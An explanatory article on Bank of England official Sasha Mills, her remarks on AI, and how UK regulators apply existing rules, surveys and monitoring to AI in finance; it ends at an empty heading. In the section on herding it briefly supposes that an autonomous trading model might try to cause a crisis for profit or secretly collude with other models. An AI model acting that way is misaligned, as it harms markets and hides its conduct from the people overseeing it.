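# Sasha Mills and the Bank of England's approach to regulating AI in financial markets

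## Sasha Mills's role and what Mills said about AI in 2025

Sasha Mills is the Bank of England's Executive Director for Financial Market Infrastructure. She leads the supervision of the UK's clearing houses, its securities settlement system and its main payment systems. These are all types of financial market infrastructure (FMI), which are firms or systems that clear, settle or record payments and trades for the rest of the financial system. As financial firms adopt artificial intelligence, UK regulators have had to decide whether their existing rules can deal with it, and Mills is one of the officials whose speeches mention the subject briefly. Two of her 2025 speeches, one in February and one in October, contain four sentences in total on AI and machine learning. Most of what the Bank has published on AI comes from other officials or from the institution itself.

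The "Mills Review" of AI in retail finance, a project of the Financial Conduct Authority, is by Sheldon Mills, a different person.

### The post and the firms it covers

Before taking her current post, Mills ran the Bank's Resolution Directorate, which prepares for the failure of banks and clearing houses. Before that, she was a director of policy for banks and insurers, according to her staff biography, the Bank of England's *Sasha Mills*. She represents the Bank on the international committee of central banks that sets standards for payment and clearing systems.

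Her directorate supervises three UK clearing houses (ICE Clear Europe, LCH and LME Clear) and one securities depository, Euroclear UK & International, which transfers shares and government bonds from seller to buyer after a trade. It also supervises payment systems, including Bacs (salaries and direct debits), Faster Payments (online and mobile transfers), CHAPS (high-value payments) and Visa Europe. The Bank of England (2026) put the daily flows at trillions of pounds of cleared contracts, over £1 trillion of securities transactions and over £400 billion of payments in its annual report on the sector. The Bank can write rules for clearing houses and depositories, give firms binding directions and fine them. Between June 2025 and February 2026 it fined Vocalink, the technology company behind Bacs and Faster Payments, £11.9 million for failing to comply fully with a direction.

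### What a clearing house does, and how its failure would spread

When a bank agrees to buy copper from a trading firm in three months at a price fixed today, each side depends on the other still being solvent then. A clearing house, or central counterparty (CCP), removes that dependence by replacing the contract with two, one in which it sells to the bank and one in which it buys from the trading firm. Both sides give it collateral, called margin, and its members also pay into a shared fund. If the trading firm fails, the CCP still owes the bank its copper at the agreed price. It pays for a replacement contract from the failed firm's margin, then from the shared fund if the margin runs out.

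The arrangement worked in 2008. Mills (2025) recalled in *Financial Market Infrastructure (FMI) regulation in a changing world* that creditors of the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers dealt fairly easily with losses on its cleared derivatives, because the CCPs held its collateral, but spent years dealing with losses on the uncleared ones.

But as Mills put it, "in managing risk, FMIs centralise it". If a CCP could not pay, all the firms with contracts there would face losses at once, and many of them are large international banks that also trade with one another. CCPs can also spread stress without being close to failure, because they ask for more margin when markets swing and members have to find the cash immediately. In its previous annual report, the Bank of England (2025) said that large increases in margin in March 2020 left some market participants needing much more cash than they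 had expected, which may have worsened the strain.

The same report describes how the London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading on 8 March 2022 after extreme price moves and cancelled that day's trades. LME Clear also stopped clearing new nickel contracts. Confidence in the nickel market fell. Later reviews found failings in LME Clear's governance and risk management, and the Bank appointed an outside expert who spent two years monitoring the work to fix them.

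### Who supervises what

Mills does not supervise banks or trading firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and large investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate body, regulates how firms treat their customers and behave in markets, and oversees trading venues. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), also within the Bank, looks for risks to the financial system as a whole and does not supervise individual firms. A bank that uses an AI model to approve loans therefore has to satisfy the PRA and the FCA, while a clearing house that used one to set margin would have to satisfy Mills's directorate.

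Mills also shares decisions within her own field. She leads the directorate with its director, Simon Morley, and it falls under Sarah Breeden, the Deputy Governor for Financial Stability. A Financial Market Infrastructure Committee holds the Bank's formal powers over FMIs. Its members are Mills, the Governor, other senior officials and independent members, and it decides by consensus where it can and otherwise by majority vote.

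### February 2025: monitoring and stress tests

On 10 February 2025 Mills spoke to the chairs, chief executives and independent directors of the UK's FMI firms about her priorities for the year: operational resilience, safe innovation and financial resilience. She included innovation partly because the law has, since January 2024, given the Bank a secondary objective to facilitate innovation in clearing and settlement. The Bank's primary objective towards FMIs is to protect financial stability.

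Mills raised AI in the part on innovation. She said new payment technology brings efficiencies as well as risks, and can make FMIs more resilient when firms implement it safely. Her example was the "huge potential" of AI "as a tool to help monitor market activity and risk". She did not elaborate, describe a system or name a firm that had one. The context suggests she meant FMIs monitoring their own markets, though her words could also apply to a regulator. Although her remark was brief, the trade publication Finadium's *BoE's Mills outlines regulation priorities for FMIs* opened with AI in market monitoring.

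Mills also said that more computing power and "techniques like machine learning" may allow the Bank to assess firms' resilience from its desks more often and more widely. She had in mind more regular stress tests against a wider range of scenarios. A stress test of a central counterparty (CCP) assesses whether the CCP's resources would cover the losses if markets moved violently and its largest members failed. Traditionally, the supervisor writes one severe scenario and the CCPs supply data for it, which is slow. In a desk-based test, the supervisor uses its own model and data it already holds.

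This is Mills's only remark on the subject that can be compared with later results, and the Bank moved in the direction she described. For its 2025 test, it generated 50,000 scenarios, selected about 1,000 of the most severe and checked whether each CCP could survive the default of the two member groups that would use the most of its shared resources. Only ten scenarios used up the money the CCPs had set aside in advance, and those ten involved shocks well beyond the historical worst. The Bank now has a simplified version of the test that it can run for any date without asking FMIs for more data.

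It is less clear whether machine learning had much to do with it, so Mills was probably right to say "may". The Bank describes drawing scenarios from a statistical distribution fitted to historical data, which is an older kind of technique, and the desk-based work had begun before she spoke.

Mills named cyber attacks and outside suppliers among the most significant threats to FMIs' operations, but she did not connect either with AI.

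### July and October 2025: tokenisation first, AI second

Mills's speech at the City Week conference on 2 July 2025, "Building tomorrow's markets: the digitalisation of finance", was about distributed ledger technology, the shared record-keeping behind blockchains, and in particular tokenisation, the issuing of assets such as bonds as digital tokens on such a ledger. Lambert (2025), in *Time for a "New Generation" Financial System that's Fit for London*, quoted her at length. She complained that 75% of spending on post-trade infrastructure went on "keeping the lights on", and discussed temporarily limiting each person's holdings of stablecoins, privately issued digital money with a steady value, to about £10,000 to £20,000. If Mills mentioned AI, it does not appear in Lambert's account or in the summaries in Hogan Lovells' *Bank of England* (2025), a law firm's note, and by Regulation Tomorrow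 (2025), a legal news site.

Mills mentioned AI again on 8 October, at an industry conference in Amsterdam, and again gave it less attention than distributed ledgers. After several paragraphs on ledgers, Mills (2025) added in *From new ideas to new market structures* that AI, machine learning and "data-driven innovations" could also improve how FMIs "optimise operations and build resilience". She then warned that sound risk management must accompany new technology. The warning covers AI by implication, but her examples were all of ledgers: cyber risks where one ledger connects to another, and doubt over who is responsible when a system comes under stress.

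She also described what she would ask an established firm that wanted to bring in a new technology: whether it introduces new risks and how the firm will manage them, what new dependencies or conflicts arise and who governs them, and how the firm will handle the changeover. These questions aren't specific to AI, but they are the best guide in either speech to how Mills would treat an FMI that came to her with an AI system. They also fit her wider principle of "same risk, same regulatory outcome".

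The other October passage, on the Digital Securities Sandbox, is Mills's most concrete statement about AI that year. The Bank and the FCA run the sandbox jointly, and firms use it to issue, trade and settle real securities on new technology under temporarily modified rules and within set limits. Mills said the Bank asks applicants and participants to submit all their regulatory documents in machine-readable form "so we can leverage the efficiencies from AI in our reviews". In this case the supervisor is using AI, on paperwork from a small group of firms (the Bank had admitted sixteen by its 2026 report). Mills did not explain whether the AI only sorts and summarises the documents or also flags problems, or how staff check its output. It would be useful for the Bank to publish these details, since it expects firms to govern their own models carefully.

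### AI in the directorate's annual reports

Mills's directorate also describes its work in the Bank's annual reports on FMI supervision, which give AI more space than her speeches do. The June 2025 report includes results from a survey of existing and emerging FMIs that March and April, in which firms told the Bank they were investing substantially in AI and machine learning to fight payment fraud, strengthen cyber defences and automate services. This gives some support to what Mills said in October about operations and resilience, although the firms were describing their own investment and the Bank did not publish spending figures. In the same report, the Bank listed AI, cloud computing and distributed ledgers among technologies that make supervision both harder and more efficient.

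A year later, the emphasis had shifted to how attackers use AI. Breeden wrote in the foreword to the June 2026 report that advances in AI were increasing cyber risk and dependence on outside suppliers. The Bank of England wrote in a separate box on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, that AI already helps defenders but also lets attackers work faster, on a larger scale and with more precision. Attackers can use it to research targets, deceive staff, find software flaws and write malware.

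The Bank responded mostly by applying an existing expectation more strictly. FMIs should assume that an attack will succeed and keep investing in their ability to recover. Each firm must already set an "impact tolerance", a limit on how much disruption to an important service it can allow, and the Bank now expects firms to stay within that limit in severe but plausible AI-driven attacks too. The Bank also published guidance on defences with the National Cyber Security Centre and an industry group, and FMIs will be able to take part in its regular survey of AI use.

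None of this contradicts Mills's speeches, but they leave out the danger that her own directorate treated as the most pressing in a report sixteen months after the first speech. Timing may be part of the reason, since the Bank attributed the change to a recent jump in what the models can do.

### Mills's own words and the Bank's

Little of the Bank's position on AI is Mills's own. In her February and October speeches, she said that AI could help monitor markets and risk, that machine learning might allow more frequent stress tests, that AI could improve FMIs' operations and resilience, and that the Bank wanted to use AI in sandbox reviews. All four points are about benefits, and two are about the Bank's own use of the technology. She proposed no rule on AI in either speech. Even these remarks partly reflect the institution, since Mills thanked twelve colleagues for contributing to the February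 speech and seventeen for helping with the October one, including Breeden both times.

The Bank and Breeden made fuller statements about AI than Mills did. The Bank of England's *The BoE's approach to innovation in AI, DLT, quantum computing* set out its general position in October 2025, the month of the Amsterdam speech. In *Agents of change*, a speech on AI and financial stability, Breeden (2026) told a central banking conference in June 2026 that AI was "reshaping finance at speed".

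In February 2026, Mills told the heads of FMI firms that the Bank takes a "technology-agnostic" approach, meaning that it avoids requiring or forbidding particular technologies. The Bank of England reported this in a passage about whether CCPs should accept tokenised assets as collateral, not about AI. It added that it aims to take the same approach throughout its policy and supervision, so it can reasonably be inferred that the approach extends to AI. The detailed argument for regulating AI in this way comes from elsewhere in the Bank and from the FCA.

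## The case for applying existing rules to AI

The argument for regulating AI through existing rules is that they are meant to prevent harms that can arise with or without AI. A clearing house that collects too little margin is in danger whether it calculated the margin with a simple formula or a neural network. A rule about how much of a possible loss the margin must cover applies to both, so the regulator does not need a separate rule for the neural network.

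In October 2025, Mills expressed her version of this idea as "same risk, same regulatory outcome". She said that the outcome for the financial system matters more to the Bank than the technology. In her view, the existing framework is sometimes adaptable enough for a new development, but at other times the Bank may need to clarify or adapt its rules. She added that this approach may mean regulating less overall, especially while a new business is small. She was speaking about new technology in general, so applying her remarks to AI is an inference.

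Rules written specifically for AI would need a definition of AI, which is hard to write. Banks have scored borrowers with statistical models for decades, and no clear line separates those models from machine learning. Under any definition, two models with the same use and the same faults could be regulated differently, and firms would have a reason to choose the one with lighter rules. The definition would also go out of date quickly. Firms already have the staff, committees and records to comply with existing rules.

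The Bank of England accepts that general rules can miss what is unusual about a technology. In its October 2025 paper on innovation, it wrote that "technology-agnostic does not mean technology-blind", and that it may issue guidance where firms find it difficult to tell how existing rules apply. It gave cloud computing as an example. The PRA's statement on outsourcing, SS2/21, covers all outsourcing, but the PRA wrote it with the particular features of cloud services in mind and set conditions for using them safely. The Bank has equivalent statements for FMIs.

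The cloud precedent is encouraging, though AI is probably a harder case. Firms buy cloud services from suppliers, and outsourcing rules already covered suppliers. But some AI models change their behaviour as new data arrives, which raises questions about the model itself.

### What firms told the regulators

In a joint discussion paper, *DP5/22* (2022), the Bank of England and the FCA explained how their rules applied to AI and asked firms how the rules might need to change. Breeden (2026) summarised the feedback in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to the chair of the Commons Treasury Committee. Many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to adopting AI safely and responsibly. Respondents also said live guidance or examples of best practice could help, called for regulators to coordinate at home and abroad, and raised concerns about firms' growing use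 of other companies' models and data.

Firms gave a similar answer in late 2025, when the Bank held three roundtables, one for smaller and UK-focused banks, one for the largest global banks and one for insurers. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants at all three supported the PRA's framework, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules or guidance on AI. Firms that operate in several countries complained that differences between the UK, US and EU approaches raise their costs and slow them down.

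This is decent evidence that existing rules do not stop firms from using AI, but weaker evidence that the rules make AI safe. Regulated firms have an interest in avoiding new obligations, and the Bank had called the roundtables to learn what was holding adoption back. Several participants also said that the traditional way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. They wanted risk managers to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do.

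### SS1/23, the PRA's model risk principles

Several participants singled out SS1/23, the PRA's supervisory statement on model risk, as pragmatic and helpful. Model risk is the chance that a wrong or misused model leads to losses or bad decisions. The PRA published the statement on 17 May 2023, and it took effect a year later. Supervisory statements contain expectations rather than binding rules, but supervisors judge banks against them.

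The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) covers UK-incorporated banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA narrowed the scope to these firms after consultation, according to *PS6/23* (2023). *SS1/23* does not cover smaller banks without that permission, insurers, or any of the infrastructure firms that Mills supervises. At the firms it covers, it applies to every model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology and whether the firm built the model or bought it.

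If a bank wanted to use a machine-learning model to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, the five principles in the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* would apply.

The bank first identifies and classifies the model. The PRA defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, mathematical or similar techniques to turn input data into output. The output can be qualitative, so a system that writes text can qualify. The bank records the model in an inventory, with its purpose, assumptions, known limitations and validation findings. It also places the model in a tier according to its importance and complexity, and models in higher tiers get closer checks. When choosing the tier for a model that uses newer techniques, the bank may also consider how well people can understand the model's workings and how much room there is for bias.

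The next principle is governance. The board sets a "model risk appetite", the kinds and amount of model risk it will accept, and should understand the most important models well enough to challenge their results. The bank also names a senior manager who is responsible for the whole framework. This ties SS1/23 to the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for defined parts of a firm. The board and senior managers stay responsible even if the bank buys the model from another company. The bank must make sure that the model was validated as strictly as its own models are, which may be difficult if the supplier will not disclose how it trained the model.

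Under the third principle, on development and use, the bank shows that its data represents the borrowers it lends to and contains no inappropriate bias. It tests the model on past outcomes in different economic conditions, on plausible future scenarios and, where practicable, against an alternative "challenger" model. If the model recalibrates itself, the bank also has to test for material changes that build up over time. Its documentation should let an independent expert understand the model and replicate the results. For bought models, such as a large language model whose training a bank could hardly replicate, the PRA asks only for enough detail to validate the bank's own use.

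Staff who neither built nor own the model then validate it. They need the expertise to criticise it and enough standing in the bank to report its limitations. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors its performance against set thresholds and revalidates it at intervals that depend on its tier.

The last principle deals with models that perform badly. The bank can adjust the model's output, restrict its use or prohibit it for certain purposes. For important models, it should decide in advance how much error it will tolerate and what it will do if the model exceeds that limit, such as switch to an alternative.

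Most of this would make sense for a model from the 1990s, and it still fits machine learning fairly well, partly because of how it was written. Breeden wrote that the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI.

### What the PRA found when it looked at AI models

The PRA reviewed banks' governance of AI models in 2025 and discussed its thinking with chief risk officers on 20 and 22 October. Twenty-one firms attended, according to the PRA (2025). Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe several kinds of problem.

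Some of the problems were basic compliance failures. A firm's policy might rate every AI model as medium complexity or above while its inventory listed AI models as low. SS1/23 already covers this, and a new rule on AI would not make firms keep better inventories.

The problem with explainability is more serious, because it lies in the tools firms use to comply. Banks commonly use techniques such as SHAP and LIME to estimate how much each input, such as a borrower's income, contributed to a prediction. These techniques assume that the inputs are unrelated, but in real data they rarely are (people with high incomes tend to have more savings). PRA researchers compared the techniques' rankings of inputs with the true ranking. In some cases, the techniques ranked an input second when its true rank was 35th. The PRA concluded that the techniques are likely to mislead firms about which inputs matter,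 and therefore about how the model behaves.

The PRA also warned about overfitting, in which a model learns random noise in its training data along with the real patterns. The usual check is to hold back some of the data and test the model on it. This does not help if the whole sample is unrepresentative. A loan default model that a bank trained and tested only on years of low unemployment could pass this check and still predict poorly in a recession.

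Most firms tied the frequency of monitoring to a model's tier but set no numerical limits. The PRA said checking every six months may not be enough for a model that recalibrates itself. It suggested numerical triggers for revalidation, fallback models that the bank has approved in advance and, in extreme cases, kill switches. It also said a simpler model may be better where AI improves performance only a little.

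Each of these points fits under one of the five principles, which is good evidence for the PRA's approach. But a bank that read only SS1/23 would not learn that its explainability tools are unreliable or that six months may be too long. The PRA seems to have recognised this, because it ended the session by asking firms what further guidance they needed.

### Developments in 2026

In her April 2026 letter, Breeden wrote that the Bank intended to build on SS1/23 that year, using examples of good practice from firms. The PRA amended SS1/23 later that month, but the changes were not about AI. Under the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a bank that gains permission to use its own capital models for the first time has twelve months to meet SS1/23. Banks with permission must also assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23 instead of an older statement. In *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny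 under SS1/23*, an article for the consultancy Grant Thornton, Lagan called the stress-testing change a genuine tightening and pointed out that it covers any machine learning in those models.

Officials also defended the emphasis on senior managers. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, thought overall accountability mattered more than keeping a person involved in an AI system's decisions. This supports using existing rules, because a named executive can answer for a system that works too fast for anyone to check each decision.

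The FCA did more to meet the request for practical examples. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, describes cases of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA published non-binding practices in November, but these concerned AI and cyber attacks, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). The PRA does not appear to have published its own addition on AI to SS1/23 by early December.

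### The rules for infrastructure firms

Clearing houses, depositories and payment systems have a different set of rules. The broadest are the Bank's Fundamental Rules, which took effect on 18 July 2026. *The countdown begins*, a note by the law firm Linklaters, describes them as the Bank's first use of its new powers to set high-level rules for these firms. The rules also cover the payment systems' specified service providers.

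The Bank of England's *Fundamental Rules for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2025) describes the rules as outcomes the Bank expects, including on financial resources and operational resilience. Fundamental Rule 10 requires a firm to understand and manage the risks it may pose to the financial system as a whole. According to A&O Shearman's *BoE publishes fundamental rules for FMIs* (2025), the Bank clarified after consultation that a firm need not act to reduce those risks if doing so would compromise its own resilience.

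CCPs must also follow detailed rules on margin, which the UK inherited from the EU in a regulation called UK EMIR. Under these rules, a CCP needs independent validation and the regulator's approval before significantly changing its margin model. The Bank is moving most of the rules into its own rulebook, including the technical standard on margin (153/2013), according to A&O Shearman's *BoE consults on future regulatory framework for CCPs* (2025). The trade publication FOW (2025) quoted Mills promising "an adaptable and dynamic rulebook". The Bank has proposed a shorter and simpler process for approving margin models, with published timelines, but as of June 2026 it had not issued its final policy.

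Separate policies cover outsourcing and operational resilience. The Bank expected FMIs to comply with the resilience policy by the end of March 2025, and it tracks their progress through their self-assessments.

These firms differ most from banks in personal accountability. The Senior Managers Regime covers banks, insurers and investment firms, but does not appear to reach clearing houses or payment systems yet. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 allows the Treasury to create a similar regime for CCPs and depositories. The government has lately focused more on lightening the existing regime. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* deals with proposals such as reducing the number of senior roles that need a regulator's advance approval.

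### A clearing house with a machine-learning margin model

Many margin models estimate "value at risk", a level that losses on a member's position should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. Suppose a clearing house for metals wants to replace its model with a machine-learning one that uses many more kinds of data and retrains itself every month. The firm expects the new model to detect trouble sooner and require less margin in calm markets. The questions Mills said she might ask an established firm show how far the existing rules would cover this change.

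She might begin by asking whether the technology introduces new risks and how the firm will manage them. The inherited standard is clear on how much margin is enough. Whatever the model, margin must cover losses with 99.5% confidence for over-the-counter derivatives, which firms trade directly with each other, and 99% for other products. The clearing house must also compare its margin with actual results every day. At 99%, losses should exceed margin on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year.

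However, a year of results is weak evidence that a model is sound. If a model covers losses on only 98% of days, and its failures are independent, there is still about a one-in-eight chance that it will fail on two days or fewer in a year and look sound. Older models have this problem too, but a model that retrains every month never has a year of results for any one version. It is also unclear whether each retraining would count as a significant change that needs approval. If every retraining needed approval, the model would be impractical. Otherwise, the clearing house could end up with a very different model from the one the Bank approved. SS1/23 deals with this kind of gradual change, but only for banks.

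The new model might also raise margin more sharply when markets fall, just as members are short of cash. The inherited standard requires CCPs to limit such swings, for instance by holding a 25% buffer that they can run down under stress, and Rule 10 requires the clearing house to consider the effect on other firms. But it is hard to tell from these rules how sharp an increase is too sharp. The Bank has said that the clearing house need not compromise its resilience, and the clearing house could argue that charging less would do so.

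Mills next asked about new dependencies and conflicts, and how the firm would govern them. If the clearing house buys the model or runs it on another company's computers, the outsourcing policy applies and the clearing house remains responsible. The policy helps less if the supplier updates the model without explaining what changed. The clearing house may also have a conflict of interest, because lower margin attracts business. The coverage requirement limits how far it can lower margin, but with a complicated model it may be hard to tell a real improvement in accuracy from a choice that happens to reduce margin.

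Governance also involves explaining the model to people outside the firm. The Bank is strengthening CCPs' margin rules so that members and their clients can understand and predict their margin calls and have the cash ready. A machine-learning model makes this harder. The clearing house could let members test their own portfolios on a simulator, but if it relied on SHAP or a similar technique to explain the results, it would face the weakness that the PRA found at banks. The Bank could act against the clearing house itself over the model, but the clearing house apparently would not have to name a senior manager with personal responsibility for it, as a bank would.

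Mills's last question was how the firm would manage the transition. The clearing house would need approval before switching, and it would be sensible to run both models side by side for some months. It would also have to keep its important services within its impact tolerances if the new model failed. It could not just turn the model off, because it would still need a margin figure for the next call. The resilience policy is therefore a reason to keep a fallback, but the clearing house would have to judge whether the old model, which its staff might no longer maintain, was good enough. The Bank could settle this, and when retraining counts as a significant change, in the rulebook it is preparing for CCPs. Mills allowed for this kind of clarification in October 2025.

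## What the Bank monitors and what it has found

The Bank has no rules specifically for AI, so it has to be able to tell when it needs some. Existing rules mostly apply to one firm at a time, so they may not cover dangers that build up across many firms. The Bank therefore gathers information on AI from surveys, supervisors, market contacts and a discussion forum. By late 2026 it had found that most firms that answered its survey used AI, and many used AI agents, which plan and take actions with little human input. Very few let agents act on their own in important matters.

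### The four areas the FPC watches

The FPC set out its concerns about AI in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). They cover banks' and insurers' main decisions, financial markets, AI suppliers and cyber attacks.

Banks and insurers could use AI to decide whom to lend to or what to charge for insurance. If many banks built credit models from the same open-source components, one hidden error could lead them all to underestimate the same risk. They would lend too cheaply, take losses together and then cut lending to the wider economy. The FPC compared this with the run-up to the 2008 crisis, when lenders collectively mispriced risk. In April 2025 the danger still seemed distant for lending, as supervisors reported that the use of AI in credit risk management was at an early stage overall. Some firms did use established techniques to screen applicants and price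 loans. Insurers already used AI widely to support pricing and underwriting.

Financial firms also depend on outside companies for models, computing and data. If many banks ran customer services on the same supplier's model, an outage could stop them all from making urgent payments. In July 2024 a faulty update from one supplier, the security company CrowdStrike, temporarily stopped some banking and payment services. If a supplier's failure could threaten the financial system, the Treasury can designate it as a critical third party, which places it under direct oversight. The FPC said some providers of data and AI models might qualify in future.

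The FPC expected AI to help both cyber attackers and defenders, and was unsure of the overall effect on stability. Firms' own AI systems also give attackers new targets. An attacker might corrupt a model's training data, or trick a customer-facing chatbot into revealing confidential information. The Bank has since become more worried about cyber threats and will include those from frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

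The Bank also monitors the money going into AI. Breeden wrote in her April 2026 letter that technology companies had mostly paid for AI infrastructure with their own cash and money from shareholders, but that borrowing was growing quickly. A sharp fall in AI-related share prices could therefore do more damage later in the decade. Early in 2026, fears that AI would disrupt software companies contributed to a sell-off in their shares and to worries about private lenders exposed to them.

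### How similar models could cause a sell-off

In financial markets, the FPC is mainly concerned about herding, in which many participants take the same positions or sell at the same time and so amplify price moves. Herding is much older than AI, but AI could make it more common.

Trading firms might use the same few models or data sets, or arrive separately at similar designs. Their models would then tend to interpret news in the same way and favour the same trades. The firms would not have to coordinate, and each position might look sensible on its own.

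Borrowing makes it dangerous for many funds to hold similar positions. Suppose a fund has £100 million of its own money, borrows £400 million and buys £500 million of government bonds. Its lenders let it hold bonds worth at most five times its own money. If bond prices fall by 4%, the fund loses £20 million, leaving it with £80 million of its own money and £480 million of bonds. It can now hold only £400 million of bonds, so it has to sell £80 million. The market could probably absorb that sale, but if fifty such funds hold the same position, they have to sell £4 billion at once, which pushes the price down further and forces more sales. Margin calls from clearing houses may add to the pressure to sell.

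Each fund in this example follows the rules and judges its own limits correctly, but it ignores how its sales affect the others. Supervising the funds one by one might therefore not prevent the problem. The damage could also spread to governments and companies, which borrow in bond markets and would have to pay more to do so.

AI could also reduce herding. Funds with better risk models might be better prepared for a price fall. The FPC also cited the Financial Stability Board's suggestion that investment managers could offer clients more customised portfolios, which would make their holdings less alike. The FPC did not say which effect would be stronger.

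A more autonomous trading model might also learn that it makes more money in a crisis and try to cause one, or it might collude with other models without its managers noticing. The Bank is studying AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets, in a joint project described in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### The 2026 AI Survey

The Bank and the FCA survey financial firms about AI roughly every two years. They published the fourth survey on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents.

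Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Productivity and coding agents were the most common. The firms gave their agents quite different amounts of freedom:

- 80% had agents that support human decisions.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions.
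- 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time.

At most 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. Large trading firms seem equally cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Financial Times report.

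These figures suggest that markets driven by autonomous AI are not close. They are less reassuring about herding, because traders at many firms will still end up with similar positions if they accept similar recommendations from similar models, even when those models have no authority to trade.

The results on suppliers are more worrying. Firms got 39% of their AI systems from third parties, but the share was 53% among systems they considered highly material. 凤凰网 reported that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Banks that must follow SS1/23 would fall short of its standard for bought models if they relied on such assurances.

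Firms' controls also lagged behind their policies. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half said they monitored their systems continuously, and a similar share reviewed them periodically. This is a problem because the Bank's approach depends on firms applying general rules well.

The Bank of England's previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), drew on 118 responses and is now a dated baseline. The table compares some of its results, as reported in Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, with those for 2026.

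| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material AI systems from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Share of the three largest cloud suppliers | 73% | 79% |

The regulators cautioned that the survey's respondents and scope had changed, so part of each increase may reflect who answered. The rise from 35% to 53% is large enough that it probably also reflects a real change.

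In 2024 about half of respondents said they only partially understood the AI they used. Firms also reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure, also 2%, is a share of firms rather than of AI uses, so the two figures can't be used to measure whether autonomy has changed.

The 2026 survey was also voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes. Firms that use a lot of AI may be more willing to complete a long questionnaire about it, so the 80% figure may overstate how common agents are. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* cites a separate survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which 52% of finance firms were using agentic AI. The surveys may have covered different kinds of firms, so the gap between their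 results is only a rough sign of how uncertain the figure is.

### The AI Consortium

The Bank and the FCA launched the AI Consortium in May 2025 to discuss AI with people from finance, technology companies and universities. Breeden co-chairs it with an FCA executive, first Sarah Pritchard and then David Geale. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) list 21 members at the October 2025 meeting, including staff from Santander, Nationwide, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. London Stock Exchange Group, which owns the clearing house LCH, also sent someone. Mills is not on the attendance list.

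Members' views are their own, not the policy of the Bank, the FCA or their employers. The Bank says people should not treat the discussions as a sign of future policy.

The Consortium has four working groups. The group on supplier concentration discussed the risks that a supplier's model update could disrupt many firms at once and that computing capacity could run short. Members noted that agents may make firms more dependent on suppliers, because agents typically run on models from a few dominant companies. Amazon and Microsoft are useful members for this discussion, but they have a commercial interest in how regulators treat cloud suppliers.

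Another group studies "edge cases", meaning valuable uses of AI that are complex enough to create new risks. Its members said firms were under pressure to show returns on their AI spending, which could shorten development times. The group on explainability found that people use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably, and planned to review existing guidance. Some members thought the industry should worry less about definitions and build models that are easier to explain in the first place.

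The group on contagion in financial markets discussed the herding problem, including a less familiar form of it. If many firms write software with the same AI coding models, their programs may become similar and share the same faults. Data on trading positions would not reveal this. The group also thought that similar models could make correlated errors even if they came from different suppliers.

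The minutes record plausible ways things could go wrong but include no estimates of how likely they are. In her April 2026 letter, Breeden said the Consortium would publish a report on its work that year.

### The FPC's judgements since October 2025

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC who also attends the Consortium, told the Commons Treasury Committee in October 2025 that he did not yet see a systemic risk from AI in finance.

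In April 2026 the FPC reached a similar conclusion, which Breeden reported: firms had not adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. But the FPC expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use more advanced AI. It asked the Bank and the FCA to do further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

The Bank also asks market participants twice a year what they see as the main risks to the financial system. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE Systemic Risk Survey results H1 2026* (2026) reports that 57 firms, or 66% of those asked, took part in January and February 2026. Davidson's *BoE Finds More Finance Firms Challenged By AI* (2026) says the Bank found a significant rise in firms viewing AI as the hardest risk to manage and the most likely to materialise. Even so, firms' confidence in the financial system as a whole was about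 the same as six months earlier.

By September the FPC was warning that technology was escalating risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined, as Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported. (Andrew Bailey is the Bank's Governor.)

In November 2026 the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter. The FPC said safeguards should develop as firms give agents more authority and independence. Beyond trading, it said that if customers' agents moved deposits and investments quickly, banks and regulators would have less time to respond to a shortage of cash. It also raised the unresolved question of who is liable, and who compensates the customer, when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

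### What a survey and a forum can miss

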